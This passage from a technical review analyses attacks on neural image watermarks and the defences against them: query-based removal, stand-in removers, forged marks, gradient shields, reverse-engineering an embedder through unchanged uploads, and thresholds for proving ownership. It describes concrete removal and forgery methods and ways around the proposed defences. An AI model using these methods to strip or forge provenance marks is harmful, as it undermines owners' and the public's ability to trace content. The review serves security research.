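*SurFree* (2020) traces such attacks to 1997, when watermarking researchers called them oracle attacks. The attacker searches for an image on the boundary between "marked" and "unmarked", then uses more queries to estimate which small change crosses that boundary most directly. HopSkipJump, a modern attack on image classifiers, is very similar to one of these older methods.

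Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023) adapted HopSkipJump to neural watermarks in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*. HopSkipJump blends the marked image with random noise until the detector misses the mark, then reduces the change step by step while the detector keeps missing it. This left large changes in the images, so they modified the method. Their version, WEvade-B-Q, needs only yes-or-no answers from the detector.

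In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) ran a similar attack with 2,000 queries per image. They compared two neural watermarks with Broken-Arrows, a classical one that relies on a secret key. Removing Broken-Arrows from every image took changes nearly 15 dB stronger, or more than five times as large, than removing the neural watermarks. They argue that modern neural detectors have no equivalent of the key, so publishing the detector fully compromises the watermark.

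Public detectors are nevertheless becoming more common. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) reports that Google already lets the public check images for its SynthID watermark and has announced a detection service for automated queries. Limiting queries per account is weak protection, because an attacker who prepares the queries in advance can divide them among many accounts. These watermarks identify AI-generated images rather than copied models, but a model's owner faces the same choice about whether to make a detector public.

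### Training a remover

An and colleagues consider three levels of access. In all of them, the attacker can send pictures to the image service and receive marked outputs, but never sees the unmarked ones. Access to the extractor varies:

- The attacker can query the extractor and knows that it uses only ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.
- The attacker can query the extractor but doesn't know its design, as when the owner offers it as a cloud service.
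- The attacker can't use the extractor at all, as when an authority keeps it private for settling disputes.

With access to the extractor, the attacker trains a remover $Q$, a U-Net that turns a marked image $b'$ into a cleaned image $\hat{b} = Q(b')$. Leaving out the division by the number of pixels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \beta_1 \lVert \hat{b} - b' \rVert^2 + \beta_2 \lVert R(\hat{b}) - \delta_0 \rVert^2,$$

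where $R$ is the extractor and $\delta_0$ the blank image. The first part keeps the picture looking the same, and the second makes the extractor return a blank. An and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight.

The picture part measures the distance from the marked image, because the attacker doesn't have the unmarked one. Training therefore favours the smallest change that makes the extractor return a blank, even if that change leaves much of the mark in place.

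### Estimating gradients from queries

To train the remover, the attacker needs to know how each pixel of $\hat{b}$ affects the removal loss $\ell(\hat{b}) = \lVert R(\hat{b}) - \delta_0 \rVert^2$. An attacker with the extractor's weights could calculate this exactly, while one who can only query the extractor can estimate it by changing the image slightly and comparing the answers. If brightening one pixel by one grey level lowers the loss from 50 to 48, the remover should make that pixel brighter.

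Testing every pixel of a greyscale image of 256 by 256 this way would take 65,536 queries, plus one for the unchanged image. The usual shortcut changes all the pixels at once in a random direction $v_i$. Up to a constant factor, the estimate from $m$ such directions is

$$\nabla \ell(\hat{b}) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\ell(\hat{b} + h v_i) - \ell(\hat{b})}{h}\, v_i,$$

where $h$ is the size of the change. Directions that lower the loss count negatively and directions that raise it count positively, so the sum points roughly uphill. The remover then moves the other way.

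The estimate is very rough. With 100 random directions in a space of 65,536 dimensions, it is typically about 88 degrees from the true gradient (the cosine of the angle is about $\sqrt{100/65{,}536} \approx 0.04$). It still points slightly uphill, and the errors partly cancel over many steps. An and colleagues cite methods that need fewer queries, but acknowledge that one gradient can take hundreds. They trained their removers for 100 passes over 6,000 images set aside for the purpose. At 100 queries per image in each pass, that would take 60 million queries.

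### A shortcut that works only for a single number

For an extractor with only ReLU activations, An and colleagues derive a much cheaper method. They treat the extractor as a chain of single numbers: an input $x$ passes through $L$ layers, and each layer multiplies it by a weight $w_i$. As long as every intermediate value is positive, ReLU changes nothing, and

$$z = x\prod_{i=1}^{L} w_i, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = \prod_{i=1}^{L} w_i = \frac{z}{x}.$$

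If the input is 2 and the output is 6, the slope is 3, and the attacker has found it with one query.

This derivation doesn't carry over to images. Suppose the extractor adds up two pixels with different weights, and an input of $(1, 1)$ gives 5. The weights could be 2 and 3, 5 and 0, or any other pair that sums to 5, so the attacker can't tell which pixel matters. A real extractor has tens of thousands of inputs and outputs, and dividing one image by another doesn't give the slopes that connect them. The derivation also leaves out biases, the constants that layers usually add. If $z = 3x + 1$, an input of 2 gives 7, so even with a single number, division gives 3.5 instead of the true slope of 3.

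ReLU does help the attacker more modestly, because a ReLU network is linear within each small region of possible inputs. Comparing two nearby queries therefore gives the exact slope in that direction, but the attacker still needs slopes in many directions. An and colleagues present this case as theoretical analysis and did not test it separately.

### Removal and false marks

The experiments used derained greyscale photographs carrying either Wu and colleagues' key-based watermark or Zhang and colleagues' fixed logo. The gradient-guided remover made the extractor return a blank for every image. The cleaned images scored 41.81 dB for the key-based mark and 34.81 dB for the logo.

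The remover probably had better information than a real attacker would. The paper calls gradient estimation "beyond the scope" and gives no query counts, which suggests that the experiments used the extractor's true gradients. The group's later papers on defences openly give the attacker exact gradients. The 100% removal rate shows that image changes that remove the watermark exist, but not how many queries an attacker would need to find them.

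A test with actual queries was less successful. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* reports that WEvade-B-Q removed the key-based mark from 38% of derained colour photographs and Zhang and colleagues' later mark from 53%. On images generated with Stable Diffusion, the rates were 14% and 45%. These rates are surprisingly low, because the method starts from an image that the detector has already missed and is supposed to keep it undetected. It ends very close to the detector's boundary, so rounding errors may have brought some marks back. The attack also needs new queries for every image, whereas a trained remover can clean any number of images without further queries.

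It is also unclear how much of the mark the gradient-guided remover took out, because An and colleagues don't say whether their PSNR compares the cleaned image with the marked image or with the unmarked output. For the key-based mark, 41.81 dB means a typical difference of 2 grey levels, while the mark itself changes the image by about 6. If the comparison is with the marked image, about two-thirds of the mark must remain in a form that this extractor can't read. A surrogate trained on the cleaned images might then learn the remainder, and an owner who retrained the extractor might find it. If the comparison is with the unmarked output, the remover took out most of the mark.

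The measure of success is also lenient. An and colleagues count a mark as removed when the extractor's answer has a normalised correlation (NC) above 0.96 with a white image. If a black logo covers 20% of a white picture and the extractor returns the logo in mid-grey, the answer has an NC of 0.976 with plain white, so the mark counts as removed, although anyone could recognise it. The mark also counts as recovered, because the same answer has an NC of 0.970 with the true logo. The outline of the mark is still visible in some of the paper's examples from removers trained without the extractor.

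The attacker can also make the extractor return a chosen picture. An and colleagues replaced the blank in the loss with an image of the word "COPYRIGHT" or the letters "PAMI", and also fed this image to the remover. The owner's extractor then returned the false mark for every image from both schemes, with a PSNR of 32 to 34 dB. Two examples had NCs of 0.961 and 0.984, so at least one barely passed the threshold.

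Here the owner's extractor returns the false mark, although it was trained only on the owner's mark and the blank. In overwriting, by contrast, only the copier's own extractor can read the copier's picture.

### Removers trained on stand-in networks

If the extractor is private, the attacker can train a similar embedder and extractor as stand-ins, freeze them, and train the remover on the same two-part loss, with exact gradients from the stand-in extractor. An and colleagues expect the remover to work on the real system too, because both systems learn to combine an image with a hidden picture and separate them again.

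The table compares these removers with the gradient-guided one. CEILNet is the extractor design used for the fixed logo, and the "three-part extractor" is the one used in the key-based scheme.

| Stand-in embedder | Stand-in extractor | Key-based mark removed | PSNR | Fixed logo removed | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient-guided) | None | 100% | 41.81 dB | 100% | 34.81 dB |
| Conditional GAN | CEILNet | 100% | 28.73 dB | 100% | 30.62 dB |
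| ResNet-50 | CEILNet | 100% | 27.12 dB | 100% | 28.30 dB |
| U-Net | CEILNet | 100% | 31.46 dB | 100% | 35.01 dB |
| Conditional GAN | Three-part extractor | 20% | 31.38 dB | 100% | 32.49 dB |
| ResNet-50 | Three-part extractor | 98% | 30.11 dB | 98% | 32.12 dB |
| U-Net | Three-part extractor | 4% | 41.09 dB | 24% | 10.05 dB |

Removers trained against CEILNet all had a 100% success rate on both marks, while those trained against the three-part extractor ranged from 4% to 100%. The three-part extractor was a poor stand-in even for the key-based scheme's extractor, which has the same design. CEILNet is about 34 times larger, and removers trained against it usually changed the images more, which may be why they also worked on an unfamiliar extractor. The U-Net remover whose output images measured 41.09 dB removed almost nothing.

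An attacker without access to the extractor can't measure these success rates, and so can't tell a good remover from a bad one. The attacker could train a remover against several stand-ins for the extractor at once, as *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) does for marks on AI-generated images, or could choose CEILNet based on the published results.

Stand-ins did not work for inserting a false mark. The removers destroyed the original mark, but the owner's extractor never returned the new one. Making an extractor return a particular picture evidently requires more exact knowledge of the extractor than making it return a blank.

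An and colleagues also tried the removers on a scheme with no embedder, which recognises a GAN's images using the discriminator the GAN was trained with. They measured recognition by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen image from the GAN above one from elsewhere, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC fell from 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.96, depending on the stand-ins. They report no image quality for this test, so general damage to the pictures may explain part of the drop.

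### Whether the secret key helped

The gradient-guided remover removed the key-based mark from every image, so the key gave no protection against it. An and colleagues suggest that the key made stand-in removers less effective, since two of them removed the fixed logo more often than the key-based mark. But the two schemes also differ in their extractors and training, and all the CEILNet removers worked equally well on both schemes.

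The tests always supplied the correct key. A public checking service would have to do the same, either by adding the key itself or by giving it to users, and the key would then be a fixed part of the extractor. If the owner withheld the key, an attacker's queries would return a blank from the start and give the remover nothing to learn from, but nobody else could check an image either.

Public-key cryptography offers a partial solution. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) examines a design in which the owner marks images with a secret key and anyone can check them with a public one. The secret key is meant to prevent forgery, but it doesn't prevent removal, because the attacker has the full decoder and can calculate its gradients.

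### Returning a misleading answer

*Decoder Gradient Shield* leaves the networks alone and changes what the extractor's public service returns. Let $z$ be the extractor's real answer and $\delta$ the true watermark. If the NC between them exceeds 0.96, the service returns

$$z^* = \delta - P(z - \delta).$$

Otherwise it returns $z$ unchanged. In the experiments, $P$ multiplies the error at each pixel by its own small positive number.

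Suppose a logo pixel has the value 0.20 and a blank pixel 1.00. The remover makes some progress, raising the real answer to 0.25. With a multiplier of 0.5, the service returns $0.20 - 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.175$. The attacker sees the pixel moving away from blank and trains the remover to undo its progress. An ordinary user sees something very close to the true logo.

If every multiplier were 1, an attacker who noticed the trick could reverse the sign of the gradient. The paper therefore uses unequal multipliers, so that a reversed gradient still points somewhat in the wrong direction. It also makes them tiny, often between 0.00001 and 0.0001, so that the remover learns very slowly even from a corrected gradient. An and colleagues' 2026 paper adds that the service can draw new multipliers at random for each query.

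### What the proof covers

The derivation shows that the shield turns the gradient by between 90 and 180 degrees if the attacker uses squared error and the real answer is close to the true watermark. It describes the direction of a training step and doesn't prove that removal is impossible.

Even that result holds only for the error in the extractor's answer, but the attacker needs the gradient for the image. Suppose brightening an image pixel would raise the loss by 1 through one logo pixel and lower it by 0.5 through another, so the true slope is $+0.5$. If the shield reverses both effects and multiplies them by 0.1 and 1 respectively, it returns $-0.1 + 0.5 = +0.4$, which has the correct sign. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the image's slopes are reversed, though most of them may be.

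Random multipliers are also less of an obstacle than the 2026 paper suggests when it argues that errors in direction accumulate over training. If the service draws every multiplier from the same distribution, the average gradient is the true one reversed and shrunk, so an attacker who flips the sign and trains over many queries would average out much of the randomness.

The main remaining protection is the small size of the multipliers. In the example above, a multiplier of 0.0001 gives an answer of 0.199995. An ordinary 8-bit image has steps of about 0.004, so rounding would turn this back into the stored logo value. An owner could get much the same effect by returning a stored copy of the logo whenever the extractor finds a match. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this simpler method is "reasonable to some extent".

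### Changing the input or an inner layer

The 2026 paper adds two shields. One slightly changes the image before it enters the extractor, and the other changes the numbers at one of the extractor's inner layers. Neither depends on a formula an attacker could reverse.

The obvious change would be whatever raises the attacker's loss fastest. But that could make the extractor return something other than a blank for unmarked images, and an attacker could again reverse the sign. The shield instead picks a random change $\eta$ at right angles to the gradient of the removal loss:

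$$\nabla \ell(x)^{\top} \eta(x) = 0.$$

This is like stepping sideways on a hillside, where a small step along the contour barely alters the height. The extractor's answer therefore stays nearly the same. Since $\eta$ itself depends on the image, however, calculating the gradient through the shield gives

$$\nabla \ell(x)^{\top} + \big(\nabla^2 \ell(x)\,\eta(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \eta(x)}{\partial x}.$$

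The first term is the true gradient and the second is interference. The derivation keeps only the leading terms for small $\eta$ and gives no lower limit on the size of the interference.

Giving the attacker exact gradients may favour this defence, although the 2026 paper describes them as an advantage to the attacker. The shield corrupts the gradient while leaving the answers almost correct. A real attacker estimates the gradient by comparing answers, and might recover something close to the true gradient by using steps larger than the shield's changes and enough queries to average out the randomness in those changes. The experiments don't test this.

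Changing an inner layer works the same way but takes less computation, because the shield calculates gradients through only part of the network. This method requires access to the extractor's internals, so an outside security company might not be able to use it. In the deraining tests, the output shield took 0.083 milliseconds per image, the input shield 71 milliseconds, and the inner-layer shields 35 to 60 milliseconds.

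### Effect on the remover

Without a shield, the removal loss in the 2026 tests fell to between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-12}$. The remover erased the mark while keeping image quality at 37.95 dB for deraining and 29.61 dB for pictures generated from text. With any of the shields, the loss stayed at or returned to about $10^{-2}$, and the owner could still extract the mark from 100% of the images. The shields also worked when the attacker used absolute error, added a consistency term, or aimed for a false mark instead of a blank.

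With the output shield, the loss calculated from the extractor's hidden answers rose during training, as expected if the attacker was following reversed gradients.

The shields don't affect the pictures customers receive, because they don't change the embedder. The output shield returns the extractor's real answer for unmarked images, and its tiny multipliers guarantee a nearly perfect logo for marked ones. The evidence that the other two shields preserve extraction quality is mainly example images that look the same as the unshielded answers.

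### Attackers who know about the shield

Reversing the gradient's sign defeated the weaker settings of the output shield. In the 2025 deraining test, the shield held only with multipliers of $10^{-6}$ or less. In the 2026 test on generated images, $10^{-5}$ was small enough. The 2025 paper's other robustness tests used multipliers between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, which were too large for the shield to withstand sign reversal in the deraining test.

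This supports the view that the shield works mainly by weakening the signal. An attacker with exact gradients could compensate by weighting the removal loss 100,000 times more heavily, but both papers weight the two parts of the loss equally. If the service returns rounded images, the larger weight doesn't help because rounding has removed the signal.

Both papers also test an attacker who tries to recover the hidden answer $z$. The attacker estimates the true logo by querying a marked image, assumes that every multiplier is 1, and reverses the formula. This failed, as expected, because the real multipliers are thousands of times smaller. A guess of the right size would come much closer if the service returned enough decimal places. The papers leave open whether a better estimate could defeat the shield.

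Other tests damaged the returned logo with JPEG compression, noise or random pixels before the attacker used it for training. The mark survived in every case except one, where extremely strong noise reduced the success rate to 58% in a style-transfer task. These results are weak evidence about the shield's strength, because damaging the answers gives an attacker no new information.

The threshold is a more promising target. The output shield switches off when the NC falls to 0.96 or below, and the extractor then returns its real answers. An attacker could start with images damaged just enough to cross the threshold, use the real answers to train the remover, and gradually restore the image quality. Neither paper reports trying this.

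Lee and Chang prove a stronger kind of result for a diffusion watermark. Their scheme uses a new secret transformation for each image to hide the detector's boundary. Even with a large batch of detector queries, no efficient attacker does meaningfully better than adding random noise $\sqrt{2}$ times as strong. The proof covers attacks that change the starting noise from which the model makes an image and that fix their queries in advance. However, such a scheme may be poorly suited to exposing copied models, because a surrogate tends to average out a pattern that differs from image to image.

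### Attacks outside the shields' reach

A public extractor must still report whether an image carries the mark, so the shields can't hide that. WEvade-B-Q and similar attacks need only this yes-or-no answer. Limiting the number of queries or charging for each check would slow these attacks, but altering the returned logo would not.

The shields also have no effect on an attacker who never queries the extractor. The 2026 paper explicitly excludes removers trained on stand-in networks, although these had already removed both marks from every image when the stand-in extractor was CEILNet. JPEG compression, repainting and overwriting don't involve the extractor either, and neither does an attack that uses the image service to estimate the unmarked output.

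## Estimating the unmarked output by querying the protected service

When an owner runs an embedder behind the target model, the service returns only the marked image $b'$, and the owner expects this to keep the unmarked output $b$ private. In July 2025, An, Hua and colleagues showed that a customer can still estimate $b$ by uploading carefully chosen pictures. Their paper, *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering*, appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. The attack never uses the extractor, so the gradient shields don't stop it.

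### Pictures that need no processing

Suppose a customer sends a deraining service a photograph of a dry street. The target model $M$ has no rain to remove and changes almost nothing, and then the embedder $H$ adds the watermark $\delta$. For such a picture $b_j$,

$$H(M(b_j), \delta) \approx H(b_j, \delta) = b'_j.$$

If a pixel goes in at 100 and comes back at 102, the embedder added 2. The customer now has the same picture with and without the mark. A few thousand such pairs are enough to train a network.

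The second service that An and colleagues attacked uses Stable Diffusion to edit pictures according to written instructions. They suggest masking the picture so that the service can change only a small patch. The match is probably less exact than for deraining, because Stable Diffusion compresses and re-expands the whole picture. This alters fine detail even outside the patch, unless the service pastes the original pixels back.

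The trick doesn't suit every task, because it needs inputs that the model would leave unchanged. For a model that removes ribs from chest X-rays, no such inputs occur naturally, although an attacker could send the service's own outputs back to it. Models that enlarge pictures or turn photographs into segmentation maps never return their input unchanged. An and colleagues tested only deraining and editing.

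### Undoing the embedder, or imitating it

The first attack trains a remover $Q$ to turn each marked picture back into the picture the attacker uploaded:

$$\min_Q \sum_j \lVert Q(b'_j) - b_j \rVert^2.$$

The attacker then applies $Q$ to the service's ordinary outputs, such as photographs from which it actually removed rain. Training $Q$ takes matched marked and unmarked images, as did training Corley and colleagues' cleaning network, and a copier had seemed unable to obtain them.

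The second attack trains a network $\hat{H}$ in the opposite direction, to add the mark:

$$\min_{\hat{H}} \sum_j \lVert \hat{H}(b_j) - b'_j \rVert^2.$$

$\hat{H}$ doesn't need the logo as an input because the logo is the same in every training pair. To clean an output $b'$, the attacker would ideally work out what the embedder added to $b$ and subtract it. Since $b$ is unknown, the attacker uses the original upload $a$ instead:

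$$\hat{b} = b' - \big(\hat{H}(a) - a\big).$$

Suppose a raindrop has brightened a pixel from 100 to 140. The service removes the rain, adds 2 for the mark and returns 102. If $\hat{H}$ turns 140 into 142, the attacker subtracts 2 from 102 and gets 100, the correct value. If the embedder adds 3 to the brighter pixel instead, the attacker subtracts 3 and gets 99.

An attacker with a good $\hat{H}$ could also add the owner's mark to pictures that the service never produced.

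### Why subtraction might work

Write $r(b) = H(b, \delta) - b$ for the change the embedder makes, which the paper calls the residual. Then

$$b' = b + r(b).$$

This additive identity holds for any embedder, since it only defines $r$. An and colleagues support it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the embedder by a straight line in the watermark:

$$H(b, \delta) \approx H(b, 0) + \nabla_\delta H(b, 0)\,\delta.$$

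If the embedder leaves a picture nearly unchanged when given an all-black watermark, so that $H(b, 0) \approx b$, the last term is the residual, a transformed version of the logo. But the embedder's training doesn't require this. The approximation is also reliable only when $\delta$ is small, and a logo contains pixels at full brightness.

The expansion also does not justify using $a$ in place of $b$, because the slope $\nabla_\delta H(b, 0)$ can differ from picture to picture. The attack needs $r(a) \approx r(b)$, which can only be confirmed by measurement. In the paper's examples, the extractor could read the watermark from the residual alone. However, the residual showed some of the photograph's texture when magnified fifty times, so the watermark does depend on the picture.

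The measured correlations between $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ ranged from 0.635 to 0.923. The lowest does not strongly support the approximation, though An and colleagues say the correlations do. Two patterns of equal strength with correlation $\rho$ differ by $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ times that strength. The difference is 39% of the mark's strength at a correlation of 0.923 and 85% at 0.635. Subtracting the wrong residual can therefore leave an error nearly as strong as the mark, though the extractor may not recognise it.

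### Results on two schemes and two tasks

For the deraining experiment, An and colleagues used 12,000 photographs with synthetic rain and the 12,000 rain-free versions. They trained the watermarking system on half of this data and the attacks on the other half. For the editing experiment, they generated 12,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion and split them the same way. They attacked Wu and colleagues' key-based mark and Zhang and colleagues' coloured edges, and counted a mark as removed if the extractor's output had a normalised correlation of 0.96 or less with the true watermark.

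Both attacks removed the mark from every image in all eight cases. The table gives the PSNR of the cleaned images against the true unmarked outputs.

| Mark and task | Correlation of $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ | PSNR between $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ | PSNR after undoing the embedder | PSNR after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-based, deraining | 0.800 | 34.19 dB | 33.38 dB | 33.75 dB |
| Coloured edges, deraining | 0.635 | 34.41 dB | 33.98 dB | 34.69 dB |
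| Key-based, editing | 0.923 | 37.48 dB | 31.75 dB | 32.05 dB |
| Coloured edges, editing | 0.894 | 35.84 dB | 31.41 dB | 32.60 dB |

Subtraction was better every time, but by no more than 1.2 dB. An and colleagues suggest that the embedder is too non-linear for a network to invert well. Subtraction may also do better because it changes the service's own pixels only by the estimated mark, whereas $Q$ redraws the whole picture.

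The error after subtraction has two sources:

$$\hat{b} - b = \big[r(b) - r(a)\big] + \big[r(a) - (\hat{H}(a) - a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error from using the upload in place of the unmarked output, and the second is the imitation's own error. If the paper measured the residuals on the same scale as the images, the first bracket accounts for almost all of the error in deraining. In editing it accounts for less than half, so a better $\hat{H}$ would help more there.

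The marks in these tests were also rather strong. The paper's tables don't give their strength, but its noise tests allow an estimate. Noise at 20 dB has ten times the variance of noise at 30 dB, so comparing the image errors at the two settings shows how much of the error came from the mark. By this estimate, the key-based mark changed derained photographs by about 9 grey levels and the coloured edges changed them by about 6. Subtraction reduced those errors to 5.2 and 4.7. In Zhang and colleagues' deraining experiment, the coloured edges changed the image by only 3.3 levels. If an attack on a mark that faint still left an error of 4.7, the picture would be further from the unmarked output than before the attack, even if the extractor could no longer read the mark.

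Subtraction gained 0.06 to 2.0 dB over redrawing the images with an off-the-shelf autoencoder, which removed 97 to 100% of the same marks. The autoencoder needs no queries beyond those used to get the images, so someone copying the editing service would have little reason to prefer subtraction.

An attacker with 6,000 dry photographs may not need to copy a deraining model, because they could add synthetic rain to the photographs and train their own. The attack makes more sense when the owner's model is better than one the attacker could train this way, or when unprocessed pictures are plentiful but matched pairs are scarce.

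### The same attacks with ordinary queries

To check that the special pictures matter, An and colleagues trained both networks on ordinary uploads to the editing service and the marked images it returned. Both attacks failed, as the formulas predict.

The remover now learned to turn an edited, marked picture back into the customer's original. It removed the mark but badly damaged the edited picture. The imitation $\hat{H}$ became a copy of the whole service, editing included. A perfect copy would give $\hat{H}(a) = b'$, and the subtraction would return

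$$b' - (b' - a) = a,$$

which is the picture the customer started with. In the experiment, parts of the original did reappear, and the extractor could still read the mark. The copy had presumably failed to reproduce all of it. The paper shows these failures through examples and gives no rates.

### Training a copy on the cleaned images

An and colleagues didn't train a surrogate on the cleaned images in either version of the paper, so the 100% figures apply only to the images themselves.

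The loss argument suggests that subtraction would prepare images well for copying. Suppose the residual has a part $c$ that is the same in every picture and a part $v$ that varies:

$$r(b) = c + v(b).$$

With a perfect $\hat{H}$, the cleaned image is $b + v(b) - v(a)$. The common part, which a surrogate learns most easily, has cancelled.

A real $\hat{H}$ is less reliable because it learns the mark the same way a surrogate does. Zhang and colleagues' extractor could rarely read a surrogate's version of the mark without further training, so copies evidently distort it. If $\hat{H}$ always reproduces the mark slightly too faintly, every cleaned image keeps the same remnant, which a surrogate can learn. In the extractor's output, scattered dots remained where the key-based mark had been, which hints at such remnants.

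An owner could check for watermark remnants as after JPEG compression, by fine-tuning the extractor on a surrogate trained on the cleaned images.

The loss of quality would be modest. If a deraining surrogate that would otherwise score 32 dB learned all the errors left by subtraction, its score would fall to about 30 dB. The same calculation gave about 29 dB for the autoencoder.

### A screener for unchanged pictures

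As a countermeasure, An and colleagues propose comparing the upload $a$ with the target model's output $b$ before the embedder runs. If the Euclidean distance between them is below a threshold, the service returns $a$ with a warning. The attacker gets back only the dry photograph they uploaded, so they gain no new image and learn nothing about the embedder.

Neither version of the paper tests the screener or proposes a threshold. A customer who uploads a dry photograph by mistake loses little. The harm falls on customers who need small changes. Altering 1% of the pixels by 50 grey levels gives the same distance as brightening the whole picture by 5 levels, since

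$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 50^2} = 5.$$

A threshold high enough to stop a slightly imperfect match could therefore leave the raindrops in a photograph that has only a few, or omit a requested edit.

An attacker can probably avoid the screener as well, for example by painting synthetic rain over a quarter of a dry photograph. The service removes the rain, so the distance between input and output exceeds the threshold, and the attacker trains on the other three quarters. The embedder is a convolutional network, so its changes to those three quarters should depend mostly on nearby pixels.

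Comparing the pictures block by block would catch this. But ordinary edits also leave large areas unchanged, so an editing service would have to return those areas unmarked in much of its normal traffic. This would reveal nothing that belongs to the owner, but it would shrink the watermarked area and might leave a visible seam.

### Models that mark their own outputs

Training the target model to add the mark itself removes the separate embedder but leaves the weakness. If a self-marking model receives a rain-free photograph and returns it with a mark added, the attacker has the same kind of pair as before and can use it without knowing whether one network or two produced the output.

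A self-marking model gives the owner some room to respond because it receives the upload itself. A separate embedder receives only $b$, so it can't distinguish a dry upload from a photograph that the target model has just derained. The owner could train the self-marking model to leave dry photographs unmarked, which would build the screener into the network, but the attacker could again respond by uploading partly rainy pictures.

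Wu and colleagues designed their key-based mark for a model that marks its own outputs, but the 2025 attack paper describes both of its targets as a frozen image model followed by a separate embedder. The attack's success against the key-based mark is therefore not clear evidence that it would work against such a model.

ShadowMark, from some of the same researchers, does escape this attack, because the service's ordinary images contain no mark to subtract. The owner sends a suspect model one input made from the secret key and another made from a random key. A copy counts as identified if the output's normalised correlation with the watermark is at least 0.5 higher for the secret key than for the random one. An and colleagues describe the encoded key as noise-like or abstract, so a suspect company might be able to recognise and refuse such inputs.

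### Limiting queries, and varying the mark

The attacks used 6,000 special pictures per task, and the paper doesn't report how few would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues trained their deraining surrogates on the same number of pairs, so the attack would roughly double the number of queries a copier makes. A limit on queries would have to be well below 6,000 to make a difference.

Monitoring queries is more promising against this attack than against ordinary copying. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) finds that detectors such as PRADA and SEAT, which look for unusual patterns in queries, work well against large numbers of structured queries but may miss an attacker who imitates normal use. Szyller and colleagues consider such detectors inapplicable when the copier uploads natural photographs of the expected kind. But thousands of photographs without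 rain would stand out at a deraining service. The owner could count how often each account uploads pictures that the target model barely changes.

Dividing the queries among several accounts would weaken both the limit and this check. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses extraction queries mixed with honest users' queries, but for services that process text.

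*SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's watermark for generated pictures, warns that having both the original and the marked version of a picture makes attacks much easier, especially on marks added after generation. It expects such pairs to stay inside the company when the company runs its own embedder. But if a service accepts pictures and returns some of them almost unchanged, its users can collect close approximations of these pairs themselves.

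As a precaution, SynthID-Image leaves some pictures unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones. Otherwise, a customer could upload a plain grey square and get back grey plus the mark. It also makes the mark depend on the picture's content, so a mark taken from one image is unlikely to work on another.

The second precaution does stop the simpler attack of averaging marked images and subtracting the shared pattern. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) removed several marks this way, with almost no visible damage when it used more than 50 images in its easier setting or more than 100 in its harder one. Marks that adapt to the picture resisted this attack.

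A mark that changed greatly between a rainy photograph and its derained version would also undermine An and colleagues' subtraction. But it wouldn't necessarily stop $Q$, which learns directly from marked pictures. An attacker with a good $\hat{H}$ could also search for the picture $x$ that satisfies $\hat{H}(x) = b'$, without assuming that $r(a) \approx r(b)$.

Making the mark depend on image content gives model owners only limited protection. $\hat{H}$ and a surrogate model rely on the same regularity in the mark, so a mark random enough to defeat $\hat{H}$ would not pass into a copied model either. SynthID-Image can use randomness more freely because it is meant for tracing images, not exposing copied models.

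Some later removal methods don't need the service's embedder, so neither query limits nor a screener would affect them. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) trains a network to score clean pictures higher than ones with artificial blemishes, then uses the network's gradients to estimate and remove a mark from a single image. Training on the output of four real watermarking methods worked significantly worse than training on the artificial blemishes, which were more varied.

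*Disentangle and Drop* (2026) encodes a picture as a greyscale part and a residual part, alters the greyscale part, and rebuilds the picture without the residual. It uses the same settings for seven watermarking methods, including Stable Signature and Tree-Ring. None of the seven hides a logo in the outputs of an image-processing service, so the attack's effect on the marks that An and colleagues attacked is unknown.

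## What an extracted watermark proves about ownership

An owner who suspects that a rival's model is a copy can rarely inspect it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model's images are the only evidence available without costly legal proceedings. When the extractor recovers the logo from those images, the owner infers that the images carry the mark, that the model learned the mark from the service's outputs, and that the model's maker had no right to train on those outputs. The evidence is strongest for the first inference, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

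### From suspect images to a verdict

A check has four steps:

1. The owner sends the suspect service new inputs of the right kind, such as rainy photographs, and saves the results. The inputs must not contain the mark, because a model that changes little might pass it straight through.
2. The owner runs the extractor on each result.
3. The owner compares each extracted picture with the true logo. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues count a normalised correlation (NC) above 0.95 as a match, while An and colleagues use 0.96.
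4. The owner counts the matches and decides whether the model is a copy.

Zhang and colleagues' small classifier can replace NC in the third step and may cope better with noise in the extracted picture. But its only unmarked training examples are the customers' inputs and the owner's unmarked outputs, so it is never trained on an honest competitor's images. It would also be harder to defend in a dispute, because it is one more network whose training the other side can question, while anyone can recalculate an NC.

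The fourth step has no agreed rule. Both groups report the share of images that match, but neither sets a share that would prove copying. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for a judge to set such a threshold for classifiers with secret triggers. The judge can train several independent models and take their highest score, make several copies and take their lowest score, or average the scores of both sets of models. For one trigger scheme on CIFAR-10, these methods gave thresholds of 10%, 48% and 29%. With a lower threshold, a judge would catch more copies but also accuse more honest developers.

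The same approach would suit image watermarks, provided the judge tests enough independent models. Testing more images from one model is no substitute. If an extractor mistakes one competitor's artefacts for the mark, it will probably do so in all of that competitor's images, so a hundred images from one honest model amount to little more than a single test. If $n$ independent models all pass, the 95% upper limit on the share of honest models that the extractor would accuse is

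$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 95% for one model and 26% for ten. It takes 59 models to bring it below 5%.

### When a blank counts as a match

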